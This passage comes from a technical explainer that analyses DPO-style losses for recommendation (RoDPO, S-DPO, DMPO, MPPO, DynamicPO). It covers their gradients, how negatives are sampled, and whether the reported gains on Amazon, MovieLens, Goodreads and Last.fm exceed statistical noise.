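| Random from the top 50 | 1 in 50 | 0.01 |

Top-50 sampling spreads the same total downward push over fifty items, so if the top-scoring item is a false negative, it is pushed down far less than under the hardest-negative rule. Sampling can still pick a false negative, though. If the user would have liked 5 of the 50 items, one draw in ten pushes down one of those five.

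RoDPO could have used its data to avoid some false negatives. The published sampling formula excludes only the item the user chose next, so an item that the same user bought a month later can enter the pool and serve as the rejected item. BPR excludes everything the user has bought in the training data.

The cross-entropy term also works against likelihood displacement, because it continues to raise the probability of the chosen item.

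### Results on Amazon purchases

Huang and colleagues tested RoDPO on Amazon reviews of toys, beauty products and home goods, treating each review as a purchase. The model takes item identities, product texts, images and timestamps as input, and must rank the last item in each user's history against the whole catalogue. The strongest of the 14 earlier methods in the comparison was HM4SR, from *Hierarchical Time-Aware Mixture of Experts for Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2025). The table shows NDCG@5, which counts only the top five places.

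| Dataset | Users | HM4SR, as published | HM4SR, rerun by Huang and colleagues | RoDPO | Gain over the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys and Games | 19,412 | 0.0503 | 0.0495 | 0.0521 | 5.3% |
| Beauty | 22,363 | 0.0420 | 0.0413 | 0.0436 | 5.6% |
| Home and Kitchen | 66,520 | 0.0168 | 0.0162 | 0.0165 | 1.9% |

HM4SR scored lower in the rerun than in its own paper on all three datasets, which have the same numbers of users, items and purchases in both papers. Compared with HM4SR's published scores, RoDPO's gains shrink to 3.6% for toys and 3.8% for beauty products, and it scores 1.8% lower for home goods. Huang and colleagues' figures for the other 13 methods are identical to those published with HM4SR.

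The absolute numbers are small because the task is hard. The paper also gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@5), the average of a score that is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on down to 1/5 for fifth. For toys it rose from 0.0430 to 0.0463. Together, the two measures imply that the right toy was in the top five for about 7% of users with either model. So RoDPO seems to have found few additional items and mostly moved items that were already in the top five closer to first place.

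RoDPO's leads are small enough for sampling error to matter. On toys it leads by 0.0026 in NDCG@5, and with 19,412 test users, a single value near 0.05 has a standard error of roughly 0.0014. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller than it would be for two separate groups of users, because both models were tested on the same users. On home goods the lead is 0.0003 and the standard error is about 0.0004, so that result is compatible with no improvement.

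RoDPO took slightly more time than HM4SR. A training epoch took 9.84 seconds, compared with 9.81 for HM4SR, and scoring a batch of 2,048 took 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.42. The training time is surprisingly low, given that RoDPO also has to run a reference model during training. The reference model is not needed afterward.

### Where the gain comes from

RoDPO differs from HM4SR in both its loss and its encoder, the network that turns a user's history into scores. The encoder includes a sparse mixture-of-experts layer, which contains four small networks and uses two for each input. Huang and colleagues ran several variants on the toys data to separate the effects of these changes.

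| Variant | NDCG@5 | MRR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 0.0495 | 0.0430 |
| DPO, random negatives | 0.0491 | 0.0437 |
| DPO, highest-scoring negative | 0.0497 | 0.0438 |
| DPO, top-50 negatives, without the sparse layer | 0.0516 | 0.0459 |
| DPO, top-50 negatives, full model | 0.0521 | 0.0463 |

The encoder accounts for little of the gain. With an ordinary layer in place of the sparse one, RoDPO still scored 0.0516, keeping 0.0021 of the total gain of 0.0026. The full model has 1.60 million trainable parameters, barely more than HM4SR's 1.59 million, and HM4SR also has mixture-of-experts layers.

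The row without DPO is harder to interpret because both of its values are identical to those of the HM4SR rerun. It may describe HM4SR itself rather than RoDPO's encoder trained on cross-entropy alone. If so, nobody has measured what the sparse layer does without DPO. The estimate for DPO with top-50 negatives would lie between 0.0021 and 0.0026 in either case.

DPO brought no clear gain with the other two sampling rules. Compared with the model without DPO, NDCG@5 was slightly lower with random negatives and slightly higher with the highest-scoring negative, but both differences were much smaller than the sampling error. RoDPO's improvement therefore depends on which items the program rejects, not just on a second stage of training, since all three rules had one.

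Huang and colleagues attribute the success of this sampling rule to a lower risk of false negatives. But the rule had already worked for BPR, and Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) give another explanation in *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation*. They prove that BPR with negatives drawn evenly from the M highest-scoring items optimizes a partial AUC. The ordinary AUC counts every pair of a chosen and an unchosen item, while the partial AUC counts only pairs in which the unchosen item is among those M. These are the items that compete for the top five places. Negatives drawn at random from all items mostly train the model to rank the chosen item above items it would never have recommended.

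Shi and colleagues also simulated 100,000 random rankings of 200 relevant and 800 irrelevant items. Measures such as NDCG had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the best-matched partial AUC and less than 0.4 with ordinary AUC. The correlation with partial AUC peaked at an intermediate M. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried pools of 10, 20, 50 and 100 items and got the best result with 50. They attribute the weaker result with 10 to false negatives, but the simulation showed a similar peak without any false negatives.

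On real data, Shi and colleagues drew a few hundred random candidates for each user and sampled the negative from the highest-scoring few. On Gowalla, a record of visits to places, NDCG@50 was 0.122 for BPR with random negatives, 0.141 when the negative was always the hardest candidate, and 0.181 with their rule. Across three datasets, their rule beat the hardest-candidate rule by about 40% on average. They took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

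A plot of scores in the RoDPO paper is no better evidence of false negatives. Before DPO, hard negatives tend to score higher than the chosen items, which Huang and colleagues interpret as overconfidence about items the user hasn't seen. But hard negatives are high-scoring by definition, so they would tend to outscore the chosen items even if all of them were true negatives.

The pool size may also need to vary between users, because a pool of fifty items can be easy for one user and very hard for another. *SAHC-NS* measures this difficulty for each purchase by the gap between the purchased item's score and the highest score in the candidate pool.

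The test of β has a similar ambiguity. Among values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, the best was 1, ten times the usual setting for language models. Huang and colleagues conclude that a recommender benefits from a stronger constraint. But the DPO term's gradient is initially scaled by λβ/2, so raising β from 0.1 to 1 also makes DPO ten times as strong relative to cross-entropy, and a larger λ might have had the same effect.

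With β = 1, RoDPO's pairwise term differs from BPR only in its frozen reference, and the paper does not test BPR with the same pool of 50. Results from another kind of recommender suggest that the reference may not be essential. In *Preference Diffusion for Recommendation*, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates a vector for the next item by gradually removing noise. When they added a BPR-style term with no reference model to its usual loss, NDCG@5 rose by 5% to 6% on three Amazon datasets, about as much as RoDPO gained on toys and beauty products. Training was unstable with the pairwise term alone, so they too kept the original loss.

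## S-DPO: one chosen item against many

S-DPO (softmax direct preference optimization), which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, trains a language model to write the title of the item it recommends, whereas RoDPO trains a model that scores items. The S-DPO loss compares the chosen title with several rejected ones at once, while RoDPO draws one rejected item at a time. S-DPO scored highest on all three of their datasets, but one test set contained only 95 cases.

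### Recommending by writing a title

In their slides, Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who has watched *Snatch*, *Scarface* and *Goodfellas*. The prompt lists these films and a set of candidates, including *The Godfather*, *Strays*, *Leo* and *Trolls*, and the model must predict which candidate the user will choose next. The right answer is *The Godfather*. π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes title y after prompt x.

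Earlier recommenders of this kind were trained by SFT on the chosen title, with the loss −log π(y_w|x). Chen and colleagues object that this loss ignores the other candidates. If the model gives *The Godfather* a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.916 whether most of the remaining 0.6 goes to *Strays* or all of it is split equally among the other films.

The objection is only partly right, because a title can gain probability only if other texts lose it. If the model always writes one of the listed titles, their probabilities add up to 1, and the SFT loss equals

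log( 1 + Σ π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x) ), summed over all the other candidates.

In the example this is log(1 + 0.6/0.4) = 0.916. SFT therefore compares the chosen title with every other candidate, as long as the model keeps to the list. Fine-tuned models mostly keep to it. For example, after SFT on listening histories from the music site Last.fm, 99.8% of a Llama 1 model's answers were on the list.

Comparing titles does have one advantage over SFT. When two titles begin with the same words, those words have the same probability in both, so their contribution cancels when we subtract one title's log-probability from the other's. For *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, the word "The" adds nothing to the DPO gradient, while SFT partly trains the model to make that word more likely.

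### From rankings to a softmax

A user's history tells us which item came next but gives no order for the rest. The Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to each complete ranking, so Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of all rankings that put the chosen item first. In the earlier example of three films with scores 2, 1 and 0, two rankings start with the best film:

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.665 × 0.269 = 0.665.

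With 20 candidates there are 19! such rankings, or about 10^17, but the sum is just as simple. Every ranking has the same first factor, the probability of picking the chosen item from the full set. The remaining factors are the probabilities of all possible rankings of the other items, and these add up to 1. What is left is a softmax:

P(y_w comes first) = e^(r(x, y_w)) / Σ_j e^(r(x, y_j)).

The next step is the same as in DPO. The implicit rewards r̂(x, y) replace the rewards, because Z(x) cancels. Taking the negative logarithm gives the S-DPO loss,

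L = average of log( 1 + Σ_l exp( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) ),

where the sum runs over the negatives. With one negative it becomes log(1 + e^(−z)), with z the margin between the two implicit rewards. This is −log σ(z), the DPO loss.

Conventional recommenders use the same formula, called the sampled softmax loss, with item scores in place of implicit rewards. It replaces a sum over the whole catalogue with a sum over a few sampled negatives. S-DPO reduces to this loss if the reference policy is uniform, just as DPO reduces to BPR. Chen and colleagues infer that S-DPO should beat DPO, since the softmax loss beats BPR when there are several negatives. However, their reference policy is a fine-tuned recommender that is far from uniform, so the argument is only an analogy.

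### Which negatives the gradient pushes down

Write S for the sum inside the loss. The gradient is

∇L = −β · average of S/(1 + S) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − Σ_l q_l · ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ],

with q_l = exp(r̂(x, y_l)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the negatives. The factor S/(1 + S) sets how much the example counts, like the σ weight in DPO. The shares q_l add up to 1 and divide the downward push among the negatives.

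If β = 1, the chosen item has an implicit reward of 0, and the three negatives have implicit rewards of 0, −1 and −3, then S = 1 + 0.368 + 0.050 = 1.418, the loss is log(2.418) = 0.883, and the example's weight is 1.418/2.418 = 0.586. The table compares each negative's share with its share under three separate DPO pairs, where each negative's weight is σ(r̂_l − r̂_w).

| Implicit reward of the negative | exp(r̂_l − r̂_w) | Share of the push, S-DPO | Share of the push, three DPO pairs |
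|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues say that S-DPO inherently finds hard negatives, but DPO pairs also push hardest against the negative with the highest reward. The two methods differ most on examples the model gets badly wrong. If the chosen item's reward were −5, the three DPO pairs would have nearly equal shares of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, because σ is close to 1 for all of them. The S-DPO shares would not change, since they depend only on the negatives. If the chosen item's reward were 5, both methods' shares would be almost identical.

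The paper describes negatives with high implicit rewards as the ones the model is more likely to recommend, but the implicit reward measures only how much a title's probability has changed since SFT, not how high it is now. Suppose the reference policy gives one rejected title a probability of 0.20 and another 0.001. Both start with an implicit reward of 0 and get equal shares. If training halves the first probability and leaves the second unchanged, the first title's share falls to a third and the second's rises to two thirds, although the first is still 100 times as likely to be recommended.

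The exponential function makes S-DPO sensitive to false negatives, which are items treated as rejected that the user would have liked. If one of three negatives has an implicit reward 5 points above the other two, it receives about 99% of the downward push, even if the user would have loved it. *PSL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the high sensitivity of softmax loss to false negatives in conventional recommenders to the same function. S-DPO limits the risk by drawing its negatives at random, which makes false negatives fairly rare.

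### Users who liked several items

S-DPO allows only one chosen item per example, but a user may have liked several. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the probability that all k liked items rank above all the rejected ones. S-DPO is the case k = 1. For larger k, the order of the liked items is unknown, so the Plackett-Luce probability becomes a sum over all k! possible orders, or about 3.6 million for ten items. An equivalent formula has 2^k terms, a number that still grows too fast.

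Zhu and colleagues replace this probability with a simpler one. They imagine k independent draws from the softmax over all the items and ask how likely it is that each liked item comes up exactly once. Apart from a constant, the loss is

−Σ_i r̂_i + k · log Σ_j exp(r̂_j),

where i runs over the liked items and j over all the items. With two liked and two rejected films of equal reward, the exact probability is 1/6 and the replacement is 1/8. With ten rejected films the values are 1/66 and 1/72. Zhu and colleagues prove that the replacement never exceeds the exact probability and that the possible gap shrinks as the negatives gain weight.

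Their loss equals the sum of k S-DPO losses, each with a different liked item as the chosen one and the other liked items among the negatives. The opposing pushes on each liked item largely balance, although using liked items as negatives could seem to create false negatives. The net upward push on a liked item is proportional to 1 − k · p_i, where p_i is its share of the softmax, so the item keeps rising until its share reaches 1/k. Zhu and colleagues report that the method outperforms other DPO-based losses on general and conversational recommendation.

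### The tests

Chen and colleagues used 943 user histories of film ratings from MovieLens, 6,031 of books from Goodreads, and 1,220 of musical artists from Last.fm. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 for up to five passes through the data, then trained it with S-DPO for three more. They set β to 1 and tried both three and five negatives.

In each test case, the model was given about 20 candidates and had to pick the item the user chose next. The other candidates were drawn at random from items new to the user. A language model can write something not on the list, so the researchers report a valid ratio, the share of answers that name a listed candidate.

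The table shows Hit Ratio@1. GRU4Rec, Caser and SASRec are conventional recommenders that score items, and MoRec gives such a recommender text features instead of item identities. ChatRec prompts GPT-4 without further training. TALLRec fine-tunes a language model on recommendation prompts, and *LLaRA* (2023) also feeds the language model information from a conventional recommender. The last row is the standard error of S-DPO's score, calculated from the number of test cases.

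| Method | MovieLens | Goodreads | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | 0.3750 | 0.3867 | 0.2616 |
| Caser | 0.3861 | 0.4174 | 0.2233 |
| SASRec | 0.3444 | 0.3581 | 0.2233 |
| MoRec | 0.2822 | 0.2877 | 0.1652 |
| Llama 2, no fine-tuning | 0.0421 | 0.0233 | 0.0246 |
| ChatRec | 0.2000 | 0.3306 | 0.3770 |
| TALLRec | 0.3895 | 0.4983 | 0.4180 |
| LLaRA | 0.4737 | 0.5292 | 0.4508 |
| S-DPO | 0.5263 | 0.6609 | 0.6628 |
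| Standard error for S-DPO | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

S-DPO beats LLaRA, the runner-up, by 11% on MovieLens, 25% on Goodreads and 47% on LastFM. Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 named a listed film in only 44% of the MovieLens cases.

### How much the test sets can show

The language-model scores on MovieLens are all multiples of 1/95. S-DPO's 0.5263 is 50 correct answers out of 95, and LLaRA's 0.4737 is 45. The 8:1:1 split into training, validation and test data in the paper's appendix supports this reading, since a tenth of 943 histories is 94 or 95. The conventional recommenders' scores do not fit this pattern, so they may come from a different evaluation, such as an average over several runs.

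The lead over LLaRA on MovieLens is therefore five films. If the two test sets were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.072, more than the difference of 0.053. Testing both models on the same cases can make the comparison more precise, but not by enough here. In the most favourable case for S-DPO, the models disagree on only five films and S-DPO is right about all of them. If the models were equally good, one of them would be right on all five with probability 1/16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Any further disagreements would weaken the result.

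Chen and colleagues state in their conference checklist that they validated p-values for this comparison, but the published table contains none.

The results in *AdaptRec* (2025) show how fragile such rankings are. The paper uses many of the same baseline scores, and on MovieLens it gives LLaRA 0.4421 and its own new method 0.4736, which it reports as a 7% improvement. That is 42 films for LLaRA and 45 for the new method, but Chen and colleagues' score for LLaRA is also equal to 45 films.

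The Goodreads result is much stronger. A tenth of the histories is about 600 cases, and S-DPO's lead over LLaRA is about 80 books, which is nearly five standard errors even if we treat the tests as independent.

On LastFM, the size of the lead is harder to interpret because the methods seem to have been tested on different test sets. A tenth of the 1,220 histories is 122, and the scores of TALLRec, ChatRec and LLaRA, which also appear in *LLaRA*, are multiples of 1/122. S-DPO's 0.6628 is not, since 80 correct answers out of 122 would give 0.6557 and 81 would give 0.6639. The valid ratios for DPO and S-DPO move in steps of about 0.0004, which implies roughly 2,500 cases. The 47% gain may therefore partly reflect easier cases. If several of the 2,500 cases come from the same listener, the true standard error is also larger than the 0.009 in the table.

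Even if the test sets were equally hard, the S-DPO loss would explain only part of the gain over LLaRA on LastFM. The older Llama 1 model scored 0.5980 after SFT alone, 0.147 above LLaRA. S-DPO with eight negatives raised this by 0.039, to 0.6365. Chen and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning, computing its loss only on item titles, which they found effective.

### One softmax or three pairs

To isolate the effect of the softmax, Chen and colleagues compared S-DPO with three negatives to DPO with one negative, and to DPO with three negatives in separate pairs. The last column of the table shows the Hit Ratio divided by the valid ratio, which is the share of correct answers among those that named a listed item.

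| Dataset | Loss | Hit Ratio@1 | Valid ratio | Correct among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | DPO, one negative | 0.4947 | 0.9684 | 0.511 |
| MovieLens | DPO, three negatives | 0.4947 | 0.9474 | 0.522 |
| MovieLens | S-DPO, three negatives | 0.5263 | 0.9895 | 0.532 |
| Goodreads | DPO, one negative | 0.6381 | 0.9900 | 0.645 |
| Goodreads | DPO, three negatives | 0.6628 | 0.9900 | 0.669 |
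| Goodreads | S-DPO, three negatives | 0.6661 | 0.9950 | 0.669 |
| LastFM | DPO, one negative | 0.6342 | 0.9972 | 0.636 |
| LastFM | DPO, three negatives | 0.6413 | 0.9964 | 0.644 |
| LastFM | S-DPO, three negatives | 0.6477 | 0.9980 | 0.649 |

When both methods use three negatives, S-DPO picks the correct item in three more test cases than DPO on MovieLens, about two more on Goodreads and about 16 more out of 2,500 on LastFM. None of these leads exceeds half a standard error if we treat the tests as independent. On MovieLens, even if the methods differed on only three cases and S-DPO was right in all of them, a split that lopsided in either direction would have a one-in-four probability by chance.

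Much of S-DPO's small advantage over DPO with three negatives also comes from following instructions more reliably rather than from choosing better. On Goodreads, the two losses were equally accurate among valid answers. On MovieLens, S-DPO produced 94 valid answers and DPO produced 90, which accounts for about two of the three extra films. S-DPO's score of 0.6609 in the main Goodreads comparison is slightly below the 0.6628 that DPO reached with three negatives.

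Chen and colleagues could have used a more sensitive test. They rule out NDCG because language models have difficulty writing ranked lists. But S-DPO training already computes the probabilities of individual titles, and doing the same for every candidate in a test case would produce a ranking, which gives more information than a single right or wrong answer.

### More negatives, and other language models

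The evidence for using more negatives is better than the evidence for the softmax. Chen and colleagues repeated the LastFM test with three other language models:

| Training | Llama 1 (7 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) | Pythia (2.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.5980 | 0.7828 | 0.1611 |
| DPO | 0.6084 | 0.7415 | 0.1896 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.6285 | 0.7679 | 0.1948 |
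| S-DPO, eight negatives | 0.6365 | 0.7820 | 0.2200 |

S-DPO with eight negatives beat DPO in all three models by 0.028 to 0.041. That is about 2 to 3.5 standard errors if there were 2,500 independent cases. DPO used only one negative, so the gain could come from the softmax, from seeing more rejected titles, or both.

S-DPO did not outperform SFT for Mistral on LastFM, although the paper reports a consistent improvement. Pairwise DPO lowered Mistral's score by 0.041, more than three standard errors, and S-DPO with eight negatives only matched SFT. Preference training after SFT can therefore be wasted effort if SFT has already made the model good at the task. On MovieLens, S-DPO with eight negatives beat SFT in all three models, by six films with Llama 1, seven with Mistral and four with Pythia.

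With Llama 2 on LastFM, the score kept rising as the number of negatives increased from 1 to 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15. The researchers tested no more than 15 and list this cap as a limitation.

They also report that validation loss falls faster and further with S-DPO than with DPO, which they take as a sign of more effective gradients. The two curves are not comparable because they start at different values. Before preference training, every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log(1 + K) for K negatives, which is 0.69 with one negative and 1.39 with three. The gradient on the chosen title also starts with a larger weight, K/(K + 1), which is 0.5 with one negative and 0.75 with three. Some of the faster progress may therefore be equivalent to a higher learning rate.

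On LastFM, the implicit reward of the chosen items rose throughout S-DPO training, more strongly and more steadily than with DPO. A rising implicit reward means that the chosen titles became more likely, the opposite of likelihood displacement. The short list of candidates may help explain this. If DPO pushes down one title out of 20, the lost probability can go to any of the 18 other wrong titles as well as to the right one. Using more of those titles as negatives leaves fewer wrong titles that can gain probability. If all 19 wrong titles were negatives, the lost probability could go only to the chosen title or to text that is not on the list.

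### The cost of extra negatives

S-DPO takes less computation than training on separate pairs. With K negatives, the model evaluates 2K titles across K pairs, because the chosen title appears in every pair. S-DPO evaluates the chosen title only once, for a total of K + 1. That is four evaluations instead of six with three negatives, and 16 instead of 30 with 15. Training also takes fewer steps, since each history provides one example instead of K. Equal accuracy with two thirds of the computation is a practical reason to prefer S-DPO, even without a proven gain in quality.

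However, the saving disappears if the program keeps all the pairs from one history in the same batch, computes the chosen title's probability once and reuses it. Pairwise DPO then also needs only K + 1 evaluations. S-DPO with three negatives evaluates twice as many titles as DPO with a single negative.

### The effect of β

Chen and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 on LastFM with three negatives and chose 1. Small values lowered both the Hit Ratio and the valid ratio, so the model lost some of what it had learned in SFT, including how to answer with a listed title. Very large values kept the policy so close to the reference that it learned little about the ranking.

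As with RoDPO, the best β is well above the usual 0.1 for language models, plausibly because titles are short. With β = 0.1, long answers need only a small change per token to reach a margin of 1 between two implicit rewards. For two titles of three tokens each, every token's relative probability has to change by a factor of 28. With β = 1, that factor is only 1.4.

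## DMPO and DynamicPO: when more negatives make the model worse

S-DPO puts the rejected titles into a softmax, which pushes hardest against those with the highest implicit rewards. Direct Multi-Preference Optimization (DMPO), proposed in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (2024), averages their implicit rewards instead. On one dataset, a model trained with DMPO on 15 negatives per example picked the right item less often than a model trained on one negative.

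### Comparing with the average

For k negatives, the DMPO loss is

L = −average of log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − (1/k) · Σ_l r̂(x, y_l) ).

With k = 1, this is the DPO loss. Zhu and colleagues call the average ad hoc because the loss does not follow from any probability model of rankings, whereas the S-DPO loss follows from the Plackett-Luce model.

In the earlier example, the chosen item has an implicit reward of 0 and the three negatives have rewards of 0, −1 and −3. The negatives average −1.333, so the DMPO margin is 1.333 and the loss is log(1 + e^(−1.333)) = 0.234, compared with 0.883 under S-DPO. The DMPO loss corresponds to a predicted preference of 79%, even though one of the negatives has the same reward as the chosen item.

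The gradient has the same form as in DPO:

∇L = −β · average of σ( (1/k) · Σ_l r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − (1/k) · Σ_l ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ].

The σ factor is 0.209 here, and each negative gets a third of it. The table compares the resulting downward pushes with those of S-DPO.

| Implicit reward of the negative | Push in DMPO | Push in S-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.414 |
| −1 | 0.070 | 0.152 |
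| −3 | 0.070 | 0.021 |

S-DPO pushes six times as hard as DMPO against the tied item, while DMPO pushes more than three times as hard as S-DPO against the item already far behind. DMPO can also lower its loss without breaking the tie, because reducing the last item's implicit reward from −3 to −6 raises the margin by 1, as much as reducing the tied item's reward from 0 to −3.

The DMPO paper tested the loss by training the language model on only 100 examples and measuring AUC over pairs of a liked and a disliked item. The paper reports that DMPO outperformed conventional recommenders and other language-model methods on three public datasets in this few-shot setting, and that it generalized better when the test items came from a different domain. Having so few examples puts a conventional recommender at a severe disadvantage, because it has to learn about every item from user records, while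 a language model has already learned about many films and games from its pretraining text.

These tests were unlikely to reveal problems with extra negatives, for two reasons. The negatives were items the user had rated 3 or lower, so most were disappointments rather than random items the user had never seen. The tests also used at most five negatives.

### Accuracy as the number of negatives grows

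*Dynamic Position Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tests similar to those of S-DPO. They also use Llama 2 and put 20 wrong items in each list, but they replace MovieLens films with video games from Steam. On the Last.fm data, the paper varies the number of negatives for DMPO, S-DPO and a third loss, MPPO.

MPPO (multi pair-wise preference optimization) comes from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, who designed it for chat models. It has no reference policy and no β. Its reward for an output is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p. A three-token title with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 has p = (0.27)^(1/3) = 0.65. The version that worked best for Xie and colleagues has the loss

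L = −average of log σ( N · p_w − Σ_l p_l ),

where N is the number of negatives. This looks like DMPO, since the expression in brackets is N times the gap between p_w and the average p_l. But the gradient of p is p times the gradient of the average log-probability per token. A negative with p = 0.6 therefore gets six times the push per token of one with p = 0.1, so MPPO does concentrate on the titles that the model is most likely to write.

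The three losses behaved differently on Last.fm:

- DMPO's Hit Ratio@1 was 0.622 with one negative, 0.633 with three and 0.585 with 15.
- MPPO peaked at 0.692 with five negatives and was down to 0.665 with 19.
- S-DPO rose from 0.639 to 0.675.

DMPO's loss fell throughout training. Hu and colleagues call this combination of falling loss and falling accuracy "preference optimization collapse", although accuracy fell by only five points.

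DMPO's drop is probably real. The test set again seems to have about 2,500 cases, so the fall from three negatives to 15 is about 3.5 standard errors even if we treat the tests as independent. Hu and colleagues repeated the 15-negative run on different hardware and got 0.588. The small rise between one and three negatives is within the noise. MPPO's decline may be too, since it is about two standard errors from a peak picked after the fact. Repeating the MPPO run with 15 negatives changed its score from 0.660 to 0.675, and repeated DMPO runs with two other language models scored about two points lower than the original runs.

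If Hu and colleagues used the loss above, adding negatives also multiplied the margin, much as a larger β would. That multiplier, rather than anything about the extra titles, could have caused the decline in MPPO's curve. With an average gap of 0.2, the σ weight is 0.27 for five negatives and 0.02 for 19. The total push on the chosen title is N times this weight, so it falls by more than two thirds.

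DMPO also did poorly in a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, who ranked the whole catalogue instead of a short list. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on books, films and conversations about films. DMPO scored below S-DPO in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and list length, and also below a sum of separate pairwise losses. With the larger model on Goodreads, NDCG@5 was 0.093 for DMPO, 0.118 for S-DPO and 0.125 for the pairwise sum, with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.0035. Unlike S-DPO, the pairwise sum had the advantage of using several liked items per user.

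In chat, by contrast, Xie and colleagues found that adding negatives in separate pairs made the model worse. They trained Llama 3 8B on four rated answers per prompt. With one rejected answer, the model won 19.1% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. With three rejected answers in separate pairwise terms, it won only 5.1%, but with the same three merged into the loss above, it won 21.6%. Merging negatives inside the σ can therefore work better than adding them in separate pairs.

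### Why easy negatives might do harm

Hu and colleagues attribute the decline in performance to easy negatives, the rejected titles to which the model already gives a lower probability than the chosen one. They call the other rejected titles, which the model rates at least as probable as the chosen one, boundary-critical. After supervised fine-tuning, easy negatives are far more common. Boundary-critical titles made up 6.3% of the negatives early in DMPO training and 7.6% late in training, so the model was getting slightly worse at the cases that decide its top choice.

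DynamicPO argues that DMPO averages the gradients of all k negatives, so each group of negatives contributes in proportion to its size. About 93% of the downward push goes to titles the model had already ranked correctly, and the rest goes to the few that matter.

This is true, but it does not explain why 15 negatives are worse than one. If the program draws negatives at random, about 7% of them will be boundary-critical however many it draws. The σ weight, however, does change with k. In DPO each pair has its own weight, but in DMPO all the negatives in an example share one, and easy negatives lower it. The table shows what happens to a negative whose implicit reward equals the chosen item's when the other negatives' implicit rewards are 3 points lower.

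| Total number of negatives | DMPO loss | Push on the tied item, DMPO | Push on the tied item, S-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.476 |
| 15 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.371 |

With 15 negatives, DMPO treats the example as almost solved, even if the model gives one of the wrong items the same implicit reward as the right one. Suppose that 7% of all negatives are tied with the right item and the rest have implicit rewards 3 points lower. The tied items receive about 44% of the total downward push with one negative per example, but about 8% with 15. This calculation assumes that easy titles also have lower implicit rewards, which is not true at the start of training, when every implicit reward is 0.

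Hu and colleagues found that in the last fifth of DMPO training, the chosen item had a higher implicit reward than all its negatives in only 42.8% of cases. This fits the account well, because a loss based on the average of the negatives can be low even when this figure is low. The rising curve for S-DPO also fits, because S-DPO's softmax weights each negative separately.

Hu and colleagues do not report how the share of boundary-critical titles changes during training with one or three negatives, which would show whether the extra negatives cause the deterioration. They also give no score for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. In the S-DPO paper, the older Llama 1 scored 0.598 on Last.fm after that step. If Llama 2 starts near that score, DMPO with 15 negatives may mostly fail to improve the model rather than damage it, because the gradient fades so early.

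### How DynamicPO selects negatives

DynamicPO, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, leaves the basic loss in place and changes which negatives enter it. For each training example, the program takes these steps:

1. Compute the log-probability L of the chosen title and of all 15 negatives under the current policy.
2. If any negatives have a higher L than the chosen title, keep only those.
3. Otherwise, sort the negatives into three clusters by L, using k-means (a procedure that groups nearby values), and keep the cluster with the highest average.
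4. Give each remaining negative its own β and compute the loss.

Suppose the chosen title has L = −4 and five negatives have −5, −6, −12, −13 and −20. None outranks the chosen title, so the program forms the clusters (−5, −6), (−12, −13) and (−20) and keeps the first cluster. If the second negative had −3.9 instead of −6, the program would keep only that one and drop the negative at −5, even though that negative is nearly as close to the chosen title. In training, the rule kept 3.4 negatives per example on average.

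The formula for β uses two gaps. The first, δ_p, is the chosen title's L minus the negative's. The second, δ_n, is the negative's L minus the average of the discarded negatives. Then

β = β₀ · [ 1 + α · tanh( (δ_p − δ_n − γ) / (|δ_p| + |δ_n|) ) ],

with β₀ = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 6. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so β stays between 0.5 and 1.5. In the example, the discarded negatives average −15. The negative at −5 has δ_p = 1 and δ_n = 10, which gives tanh(−15/11) = −0.88 and β = 0.56.

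Hard negatives thus get a low β, which Hu and colleagues intend to give the model more freedom to move away from the reference policy. But β also scales the gradient, so at the start of training a β of 0.56 nearly halves the gradient against the titles the method is meant to emphasize. The advantage can come only later, because the margin grows more slowly and the σ weight stays high for longer. Hu and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of the adjustment to future work. They had first tried *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which sets one β for each batch according to the quality of its data. Combined with the new selection rule, it lowered accuracy by 0.32%, too little to distinguish from noise.

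### Results and ablations

The table shows Hit Ratio@1 for Llama 2 with 15 negatives, with and without DynamicPO.

| Loss | LastFM | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.5848 | 0.5349 | 0.6383 |
| DMPO with DynamicPO | 0.6661 | 0.6728 | 0.6990 |
| S-DPO | 0.6617 | 0.6778 | 0.6948 |
| S-DPO with DynamicPO | 0.6666 | 0.6843 | 0.6998 |
| MPPO | 0.6597 | 0.6993 | 0.7614 |
| MPPO with DynamicPO | 0.6906 | 0.7226 | 0.8069 |

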